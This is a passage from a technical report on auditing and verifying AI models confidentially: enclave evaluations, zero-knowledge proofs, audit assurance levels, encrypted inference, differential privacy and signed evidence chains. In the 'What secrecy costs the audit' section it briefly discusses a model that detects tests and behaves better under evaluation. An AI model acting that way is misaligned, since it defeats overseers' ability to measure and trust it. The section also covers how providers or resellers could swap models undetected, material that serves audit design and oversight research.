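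They estimate that a production version on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. That looks too pessimistic for inference, since confidential computing slows GPUs by only a few per cent. Hazy Research measured less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Starting the enclave and loading the model take extra time, but copying the model took no more than two minutes in the prototype.

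A weaker part of the design is an optional step for models too large for the audit enclave. Another enclave quantises the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and quantised versions. The developer can then have the quantised version audited and serve the original. The statement proves how the quantised version was made, but not that the two behave alike, so an auditor who needs to know how the original behaves should test it directly.

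Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware and let readers choose which vendor's signature to trust. But each additional enclave increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of them would expose the weights and the questions.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run agreed computations on data they don't share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI). The pilot used an NVIDIA H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions.

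A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it on the real files. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. They also asked for something as simple as a web browser's padlock symbol to show that the result was secure.

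The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but nothing it protected was secret, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Harack's claim in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today" was premature, because Trask and colleagues had listed large jobs on clusters of GPU enclaves as future work, along with the risk that the timing of messages between GPUs would leak details of the model.

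A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

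Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous, since it was the cheapest model in a family Google released in 2025. Still, the trial is a big step beyond testing GPT-2, because a large company let outsiders test a commercial model whose weights it keeps secret.

The trial protected the evaluators less well than it protected Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the trial used Google Cloud's own confidential computing service. Google therefore ran the data centre where the enclave processed the questions it wasn't supposed to see, and the evaluators had to trust it not to attack the hardware physically. Using a third party's data centre would reduce this risk, but Google would then have to trust the third party with its encrypted weights.

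Reviewing each other's code can also reveal the model's design, which developers regard as a secret too, because evaluation code often has to fit the model's code closely. Tinfoil (2026), which promotes enclave-based "clean rooms" for such tests, notes that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lets each side upload partly redacted code. This hides the design, but the other side must approve code it can't fully read.

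The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Proving a score without an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights without relying on a chip maker. Suppose a developer has published a commitment *h* to its weights, and an auditor supplies *n* questions *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ. The developer proves that it knows weights *W* such that

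*H*(*W*) = *h*, and *f*_W(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for exactly *s* of the *n* questions,

where *H* is the commitment function and *f*_W is the model with those weights. Anyone who checks the proof learns the score *s* but not *W*. The same method works for other properties that a program can calculate, such as whether a model approves loans at similar rates for two groups.

The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it sees the questions. This makes the method a poor fit for secret tests and unsuitable for questions that contain dangerous knowledge. As with zkLLMPoT, the auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, but each question is then safe to use only once. An enclave can hide both the weights and the questions.

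Published audits of this kind use small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software for managing such proofs, tested on a laptop-class processor. In its example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. Each proof covers a single output, and an auditor could combine the outputs into an overall score for the model.

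| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output |
|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 110 | 0.4 or 0.6 seconds, depending on the proof system |
| Credit-risk network | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Image classifiers | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds |

The income classifier normally runs in 4.7 microseconds, so proving its output takes roughly 90,000 to 130,000 times as long. For comparison, Scaramuzza and colleagues cite overheads of 1.05 to 2.13 times for older processor enclaves.

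The times for the image classifiers hardly change with size because the software padded all five to the same length before proving them. These times therefore don't show how long a larger model would take. The ratio for the smallest model is also misleadingly high because fixed overheads dominate such a short computation. Sable, which doesn't hide the weights, could prove 500 questions and answers of 400 tokens each for a 32-billion-parameter model in about 75 minutes on one GPU.

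Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an earlier system, ZKAudit, that goes beyond checking outputs to prove facts about training data as well as models. It can check for copyrighted material or censorship without revealing the data. Its developers applied it to an image classifier and a recommendation model, both far smaller than a frontier language model.

Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that zero-knowledge audits suit occasional checks where the auditor doesn't want to trust hardware and may need to verify the evidence again months later. This seems right for a bank's credit model. But the proof covers only the model the bank committed to, so the bank could still use a different one for its customers.

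### How much an auditor needs to see

A score on secret questions covers only a small part of what could go wrong at an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the audit can still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
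|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters switched on or off; some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, safety documents and interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Weights and internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Possibly early 2027 |
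| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends $100 million on a training run.

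AAL-2 mainly needs agreed methods and better ways to protect the developer's secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, still lack basic tools. AAL-3 requires compute records with cryptographic evidence of training, and automatic detection of undeclared runs. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation that withstands active deception, and formally verified software for keeping the records.

The estimated dates for both levels assume significant investment but still look too early. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to finish a proof of concept that covers the training of one kind of model in about mid-2029. An AAL-3 audit could start sooner if the auditors accepted ordinary logs instead of cryptographic ones, but the auditors would then be easier to deceive.

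### The access auditors have now

Most outside evaluators have access near the bottom of this scale. Harack reports that developers generally let them send a model questions and read its answers, but not inspect its weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders rarely see the terms of deeper access, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

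Government institutes have had more access. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using versions trained to answer without refusing. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, under some conditions, let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. Its attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. But AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it.

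Evaluators can also work on a developer's premises, or on monitored devices that the developer supplies, under a strict confidentiality agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to taking in embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow up on surprising results and question staff, which they can't do in a sealed test. However, they learn the company's secrets, so the company has a reason to choose evaluators it is comfortable with. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

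Laws such as Illinois's SB 315 require audits, but their effect depends on how much access they guarantee auditors. An auditor limited to AAL-1 largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so a company could pass while running a dangerous system that it never mentioned.

### What secrecy costs the audit

Sealed tests make exploration difficult. A good tester who gets a strange answer changes the question and tries again, and testers find many of the worst failures this way. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor fixes the code and questions in advance and gets back one number. PySyft allows new code, but both sides must approve it. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, 20 rounds of changes would take about nine hours of joint meetings.

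The two sides could instead approve a program that adapts its own questions, such as an AI system that looks for ways around the model's safeguards. The auditor would regain some ability to explore, but the developer would have to approve a program whose questions it can't predict. If that program also returned full answers, it could reveal much more about the model than a single score does.

An enclave also can't fix a bad test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed a research proposal, but not that the score was fair. Similarly, an enclave will sign a clean safety result even if the test had too few questions to reliably find dangerous behavior. If a model gives dangerous help on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing this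 behavior.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outside researchers from finding wrong answers in it, as they often do with public benchmarks. The regulator's review in Attestable Audits helps with this. The evaluator could also publish questions after retiring them, and anyone could compare them with the hash in the log.

The hardest case is a model that detects a test and behaves better than usual. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this kind of deception to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently under test conditions. Matching hashes give no protection, because the same weights produce both behaviours. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but a model may still detect a test from the style of its questions.

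Evaluators can make their prompts look more like ordinary use, or inspect the model's internals for signs that it is holding back. Brundage and colleagues include internal inspection in AAL-2. An enclave could run it without showing the auditor any weights, but someone has to write code that fits the model's internal design. If the developer keeps that design secret by writing the code itself, the auditor has to rely on the developer for the part of the test meant to catch deception.

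### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a commercial model on secret questions in an enclave | A developer who wants the questions, or an evaluator who wants the weights, without physically attacking the hardware | Partial | Google's trial used a real commercial model, but it was a pilot with a small member of its family |
| Proving a score for committed weights with zero-knowledge proofs | A developer who misreports the score | Research | Published audits use small models, and the developer sees the questions |
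| Auditing through an API and selected documents (AAL-1) | A careless developer | Partial | In use now, but auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them |
| Auditing a whole company in a way that exposes deliberate deception (AAL-3 and AAL-4) | A developer who hides systems or training runs | Research | Needs training records and hardware checks that don't yet exist at frontier scale |

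## Computing on encrypted data and reporting with added noise

An enclave keeps a prompt or a test secret only until someone breaks the chip. Homomorphic encryption avoids this risk by letting a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data between several servers so no single server can read it. Both methods hide a model's inputs. Differential privacy adds noise to published results so they reveal little about any one person.

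### One layer on hidden numbers

Suppose a customer wants to hide the inputs 4 and 7 from a server, and a neuron in the model's first layer has the weights 2 and 3. The neuron computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 29 before applying its non-linear function.

With homomorphic encryption, the customer sends the encrypted inputs *E*(4) and *E*(7). The server holds the weights unencrypted and computes

2·*E*(4) + 3·*E*(7) = *E*(29).

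Only the customer has the key that decrypts the result. Systems for language models mostly use the CKKS scheme, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext (a piece of encrypted data) and adds or multiplies them all at once.

With multi-party computation, the customer splits each input into random-looking shares that add up to it. Modulo 101, 4 might become 60 and 45, and 7 might become 30 and 78. Server A gets 60 and 30, and server B gets 45 and 78. They add the secret numbers like this:

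1. Server A adds its shares: 60 + 30 = 90.
2. Server B adds its shares: 45 + 78 = 123, which is 22 modulo 101.
3. The customer adds the two results: 90 + 22 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101, the sum of 4 and 7.

Neither server learns 4, 7 or 11, and they don't have to communicate. To get the weighted sum, each server multiplies its shares by the weights before adding them. The results, 8 and 21, add up to 29.

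Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, and attention does this constantly. The product (60 + 45) × (30 + 78) includes 60 × 78, but server A has the 60 and server B has the 78, so the servers have to exchange disguised versions of their shares for every such product.

### Why softmax is expensive

Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and division. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so engineers approximate both with polynomials. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 approximates eˣ when *x* is small. It gives 2.67 at *x* = 1, close to the true value of 2.72, but 228 at *x* = 10, where the true value is 22,026.

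A polynomial needs more terms to cover a wider range of inputs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that a few values inside a language model are much larger than the rest. The polynomial has to cover the whole range even though most values fall in a small part of it.

A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it in a slow step called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 of these steps to process one 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B.

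Multi-party protocols often use garbled circuits for non-linear steps, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains. One party encrypts a logic circuit gate by gate, and another evaluates it without learning the values inside. The parties have to exchange a lot of data whichever technique they use. In Llama-3-8B, the non-linear function SiLU runs on 14,336 values per token in each of 32 layers, which comes to 59 million values for a 128-token prompt. If two parties exchanged just one 8-byte number for each value, they would send 470 megabytes.

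### The best results so far

Themis is a homomorphic system by Fan and colleagues. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster one that automatically plans how to divide the work among GPUs. Both process a prompt but don't generate an answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) estimated the time for each later token from measurements of one layer. Pal and colleagues tested SIGMA, a multi-party protocol, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

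| System | Method | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| Cerium | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One B200; eight B200s | 241 seconds; 43 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000; eight | 85 seconds; 22 seconds |
| Cachemir | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Write one more token | One A100 | 97 seconds |
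| SIGMA | Multi-party | Llama-2-7B | Read 131 tokens, write 1; write 100 | A100 | 22 seconds; 2,260 seconds |

TurboFHE's best time is close to the 20 seconds of a specialised system by Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*.

TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100. An ordinary H100 server processes the same tokens in about 0.03 seconds, according to Jayashankar and colleagues, so TurboFHE takes about 3,000 times as long. In April 2026, *LLM-Redactor* put the slowdown for homomorphic inference at 10,000 to 100,000 times, which now looks too pessimistic for processing a prompt.

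Generating a full reply is still impractical. At 97 seconds per token, a 400-token reply would take nearly 11 hours, and with SIGMA it would take about two and a half. In the SIGMA test, each later token took about as long as the first, which suggests that the servers reprocessed the whole prompt every time. An implementation that avoided this could be faster.

The polynomials barely reduce the model's quality. Yu and colleagues measured no change in perplexity on a standard text. Fan and colleagues measured a rise from 12.67 to 12.79, but their paper has a placeholder instead of a result for the fully encrypted run.

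Jayashankar and colleagues suggest uses in which a delay of tens of seconds doesn't matter, such as a hospital screening patient records or a law firm searching documents. These uses are reasonable if the answer is a single label and the documents are short.

### Who must be trusted, and what limits the size

With homomorphic encryption, the customer doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or assume that separate parties won't collude. But the customer has to supply evaluation keys, which let the server perform some operations on encrypted data. These keys typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes. Sending them at 305 megabits a second would take 4 to 22 minutes, but the server can reuse them for later prompts.

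SIGMA's two servers could read the prompt by combining their shares, so the customer gains no privacy if one company controls both. Yu and colleagues class SIGMA as a three-party protocol. The third party is a dealer that gives the servers matching random numbers in advance, and it must not collude with either server.

Pal and colleagues report that moving SIGMA from a fast local network to a 305-megabit-per-second connection delayed the first token by only 0.1 seconds. That looks implausibly low. A message takes 60 milliseconds to cross the slower network, so even one exchange per layer would add almost two seconds. Sending 470 megabytes would add another 12 seconds.

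Memory is the main barrier to homomorphic encryption. The weights of Llama-3-8B take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 112 terabytes once Jayashankar and colleagues encode them for encrypted computation. Their compression method reduces this to 982 gigabytes. At the same memory per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need about 123 terabytes. Adding GPUs gives diminishing returns, since eight GPUs run TurboFHE less than four times as fast as one. With mixture-of-experts models, the server also can't see which experts an encrypted token needs, so it would have to run all of them or learn something about the token.

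The barriers to using multi-party computation are the communication it requires and the need for independent operators. A developer who wants to keep its weights secret must also split them between the servers. Multiplying by a weight then means multiplying two secret values, which takes more computation and communication than multiplying by a known weight.

Merbaum and colleagues also built a private version of Maverick in which the customer's computer does the non-linear steps, so they don't have to be encrypted. The customer's computer disguises each vector with a random mask before the server multiplies it by the weights. When the masks are prepared in advance, the system generates tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, a competing system. The customer's computer and the server still have to communicate many times for each token.

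### A secret computation can still be the wrong one

Encryption hides the prompt from the server, but it doesn't force the server to run the right model. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model on the encrypted prompt, and the customer would decrypt a fluent answer without noticing the substitution. Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly exclude this attack and assume that the server follows the protocol.

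Shares have the same weakness. In the addition example, server B could return 23 instead of 22, and the customer would get 12 instead of 11. Some multi-party protocols include checks against this, but the checks add overhead.

Pal and colleagues propose to use the secrecy itself as a check. The customer hides a few test tokens in the prompt, and the server can't treat them differently because it can't tell which they are:

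1. A trusted party runs the model on many short sequences of tokens and publishes the scores it gives to every possible next token.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences, typically three tokens long, and inserts the tokens at random positions in the prompt. A setting in the attention step keeps them from affecting the real text.
3. The provider runs the model on the hidden prompt.
4. The customer compares the scores at the test positions with the published ones.

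In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary rounding differences totaled at most 10.9 across all the scores. The smallest total difference caused by changing a model was 471, after a single step of fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. Homomorphic encryption would probably need a higher threshold, because CKKS arithmetic is approximate and a threshold of 20 allows an average difference of only about 0.00005 per score for Llama.

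A provider can also cheat by running the right model on only some of the tokens. If it processes half of a 100-token prompt, it has about a 12% chance of including all three test tokens. This attack works with multi-party computation, where the servers can still distinguish token positions.

The remedy is to mix one of 100 noise patterns into the prompt. A small program then guesses from the output at each position which pattern the customer used. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern there, but the program is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail the check on 72% of 128-token prompts. The errors may well be correlated, since every token gets the same pattern. The customer could tolerate a few mismatches, but the provider could then skip some tokens undetected.

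The proposal assumes public weights, a trusted party to prepare the published scores and train the noise program, and servers that don't all collude. It adds only about 73 kilobytes of data for a 131-token prompt, so it makes sense for a customer who already uses private inference. It is a poor choice for verification alone, because SIGMA took over half an hour to generate 100 tokens, while Sable can prove thousands of tokens from a larger model in under two minutes.

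### Adding noise to a published count

Encryption does not stop people from inferring private information from published results. If a company reports 130 users flagged for misuse one day and 131 the next, someone who knows that only one new customer joined can guess that this customer was flagged.

Differential privacy limits such guesses. Let *M* be a procedure that produces a random output, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

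Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a person was in the data could become at most 62% sure.

For a count in which each user appears at most once, the provider can achieve this by adding a random number *z* with probability density

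(ε/2) · e^(−ε|*z*|).

Adding or removing one user moves the true count by 1, which changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε. If the true count is 130 and the noise is +3, the provider publishes 133. With ε = 0.5, the noise lies between −6 and +6 in 95% of cases, which leaves a count of 130 useful but would make a count of 3 worthless.

Repeated reports weaken the protection because their ε values add up. After 52 weekly reports, the total for a user who appears in all of them is 26, and e²⁶ is about 200 billion, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the provider would have to make the noise 52 times as wide, or about ±312 in each report.

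### Training with noise

Developers can apply the same idea to training. The software limits how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to the combined change, so no single example can have much influence on the finished model.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on 2,048 chips. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ of about 1 in 9 billion, where δ is added to the right-hand side of the inequality and is roughly the probability that the bound fails. Google tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no memorised text, while all the ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

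The loss of accuracy is large. VaultGemma answers 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and 6% for GPT-2. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scores 52%, Gemma 3 1B 71% and GPT-2 51%. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found more false statements in VaultGemma's writing. On AI topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

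The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the data, and seven copies could weaken the bound to ε = 14. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether Google added the noise. They can look for memorised text, but finding none doesn't prove a value of ε.

### Reports on real conversations

Providers want to know how people use their models without having employees read private conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, works in four steps:

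1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Anthropic has used Clio to study how people use Claude at work and to find coordinated misuse. But Clio relies on minimum group sizes and a model's judgement, which don't formally guarantee privacy. If the minimum were 50 users, an attacker could open 49 accounts and hold conversations similar to a target's. The target would be the only real user in the resulting group, and the group's description might reveal something about them. The attack works if the models fail to leave out the revealing details, and nobody can calculate a bound on how often that happens.

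Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, replaces the vulnerable steps with differentially private ones. It adds noise when it forms the groups and selects keywords for them. A language model then writes each description from the keywords, without access to the conversations. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the model writes, because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its privacy. The descriptions are likely to be less detailed.

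An outside auditor could use such reports to follow broad trends, such as a rise in requests for help with fraud, but not to detect rare misuse. Three users who ask for help with a biological weapon would fall below a minimum group size or be hidden by the added noise. Investigators need a separate, tightly controlled way to examine individual cases.

The auditor also needs to know whether the provider included all the conversations and classified them correctly. The auditor could have test accounts hold 1,000 conversations on a chosen topic and see whether the published count rises by about that much. This would expose a badly incomplete report, unless the provider recognised the test accounts. The provider could also run the analysis in an enclave with public code, so that outsiders could confirm that it added the promised noise.

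### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding prompts with homomorphic encryption | A curious provider that follows the protocol | Research | Tests stop at about 8 billion parameters, and each token of an answer takes over a minute |
| Hiding prompts by splitting them between servers | A curious server that doesn't collude with the others | Research | Takes about 22 seconds per token with 7 billion parameters and needs independent operators |
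| Verifying the model through private inference | A provider that substitutes another model | Research | Needs public weights and is as slow as the private inference beneath it |
| Training a model with differential privacy | Someone who tries to extract training text | Partial | VaultGemma is a complete open model, but it is small and less accurate, and outsiders can't confirm the noise |
| Publishing misuse counts with differential privacy | A reader who knows everything except one person's data | Partial | The US Census Bureau used the method for its 2020 census, but no large AI developer appears to publish misuse counts this way |
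| Summarising conversations without a formal guarantee | An analyst who reads only the summaries | Partial | Clio is in service, but outsiders can't check its privacy or its completeness |

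## Joining the evidence for one deployed system

Each of these tools supports one kind of claim, but customers often need several kinds at once. Suppose a hospital wants to check that an answer came from the model that evaluators tested in September, and that the same safeguards were in place. It needs a chain of evidence with five links.

| Link | Evidence available now | What the next link must assume |
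|---|---|---|
| Hashed weights | Signing tools can hash a model of any size, but developers of closed frontier models appear to publish no hashes | The hash belongs to the weights that the evaluators tested |
| Signed evaluation result | Schnabl and colleagues' prototype signs scores inside an enclave, but commercial testing services don't sign theirs | The tests were good enough, and the result still applies |
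| Attested server | The hardware is on sale, but no frontier developer appears to offer attested answers | Nothing has changed since start-up, and the hospital's connection ends inside this server |
| Record for each response | The same prototype, and draft formats | Every answer gets a record |
| Complete log | Merkle trees and signed receipts | The provider has no other servers outside the log |

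The links fit together only if they all refer to the same configuration. Let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ be the hashes of its parts: the weights, the inference program, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), the safety classifiers, the routing rules and the tools. The combined hash is

*h* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₙ).

The hospital then checks four things:

1. The September result has the evaluator's valid signature and includes *h*.
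2. The server's attestation report is valid and includes *h* and a public key.
3. The matching private key signed a record with the hashes of the hospital's prompt and the answer.
4. A receipt shows that the record is in the log.

If the provider replaces one classifier, *h* changes and the check fails. Publishing the separate hashes as well would show the hospital which part changed.

Sharif proposes a similar chain, in which the provider signs every output together with the model's identity and the time. Each signed statement includes the hash of the previous one, back to the training data. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for whole agent sessions, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. Both proposals are drafts, and a record in any format can still contain false entries.

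### The same weights in a different system

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group that included cyber defenders. According to Anthropic, both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the safeguards as a separate layer when the model runs. A hash of the weights therefore can't distinguish the two products, although Mythos 5 will help with requests that Fable 5 blocks.

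Safeguards can also change which model answers. Fable 5's classifiers sent some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic acknowledged to TechSpot that some of those questions were harmless. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users got a message when the less powerful model was answering, but users have to trust the provider that the message is accurate.

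An evaluator who sends dangerous biology questions to such a service may likewise be testing mostly the classifier and the older model. The result is useful, but it describes the whole service and goes out of date when the provider replaces either model.

Even a single response can come from two models. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, explains that the readable version of Claude's reasoning is a summary written by a different model from the one the customer chose. The API can also silently turn reasoning off for a request if the customer changes the reasoning setting partway through a task that uses tools. A test run with reasoning on may not apply to an answer produced with it off, even though the weights and model name are the same.

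The hospital's check would detect a quantised or fully fine-tuned model. LoRA fine-tuning is easier to miss, because a server can load the added matrices from a separate file. The hash of the original weights still matches, but the model behaves differently.

Some parts of the system change with every request. A system prompt often contains the date, and a chatbot with memory adds notes from the user's earlier conversations. Evaluators can approve only a fixed template for this text in advance, but the record for each response can include a hash of the full text the model received. The record can also show which web page a search tool returned, but the evaluators probably never tested the model on that page.

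Frequent updates make this harder. If a service has six components and each changes once a month on average, its configuration changes about every five days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

Applying this rule strictly would leave many services without a valid evaluation most of the time. Evaluators would probably have to approve some changes in advance, such as a fix to the billing code, and quickly retest after others, such as a new classifier. Someone would still have to judge which changes are harmless.

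### What providers sign today

Anthropic already signs part of what Claude produces. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning in a block with a "signature", which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer sends the block back with the next message, and the API checks that Claude generated it.

On several recent models, the API also returns an error if the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is meant to prevent distillation. A user could otherwise edit the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning, then train another model on it. The check covers all accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes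 a related feature for Gemini, which also returns encrypted reasoning that customers must send back.

Anthropic's check is close to what the hospital needs, because it ties a piece of output to the context that produced it. But only Anthropic can perform it. Anthropic tells customers not to interpret the signature, and its documentation gives outsiders no public key or other way to check it. In the documentation's examples, the reasoning has a signature but the text of the answer doesn't. The feature protects Anthropic from its customers, so it doesn't give the hospital the protection it wants against errors or deception by the provider.

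With a proper certificate, anyone could use a public key to check which configuration, prompt and answer the signer recorded. If the provider held the private key, it could sign a false statement, but it couldn't later deny having made it, so a leaked document could expose the lie. For the signature to show that the statement is true, the private key would have to be inside an attested server that signs only what it has run.

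Certificates would also help people who buy access through a reseller. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reseller may substitute a cheaper model while holding the log that would reveal it. But the reseller can't forge the developer's signature on an answer. *TRACE* proposes a different remedy, a watermark in the agent's sequence of actions.

### The TRACE record

An unrelated project, also called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), tries to put several links into one signed record. Opaque introduced the format in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

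PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, a page in the public registry of Python software, shows how the record combines existing standards:

- EAT, a format for signed statements about a device or program, provides the envelope. It belongs to a wider framework called RATS, which defines who produces evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result.
- SPIFFE identifies the program that ran.
- SLSA supplies the build record, and SPDX or CycloneDX the bill of materials.
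- MCP and A2A, protocols through which agents use tools and contact other agents, supply the list of tool calls. The record stores its hash.
- EAR holds the verifier's verdict.
- SCITT provides the transparency log.

The overall verdict in *EAR* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, can't be better than the worst individual finding. This makes sense for a chain of evidence, since one false link makes the claim false.

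The example record on PyPI lists a hash of a Claude model's weights alongside a measurement from an AMD processor. It is only an illustration, but in a real record the hash would likely be weak evidence if it came from a company whose agent calls Claude through the API. The company can attest to its own server, but that server never holds Claude's weights, so it can't hash them. The hash entry would just repeat what the provider had told the company, and the hardware's signature would make it look better supported than it is. The example also has no entry for an evaluation result or for the answer itself, so it couldn't settle the hospital's question without additions.

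Most of the claims for TRACE come from companies that would benefit from it. OPAQUE (2026) says the format can prove what an agent did, but Opaque sold the confidential computing that this proof depends on, and AMD and Intel sell the chips. The Linux Foundation (2026) promises vendor-neutral governance. Neutral governance matters more since Anthropic bought Opaque in October, because TRACE records may describe Anthropic's own models.

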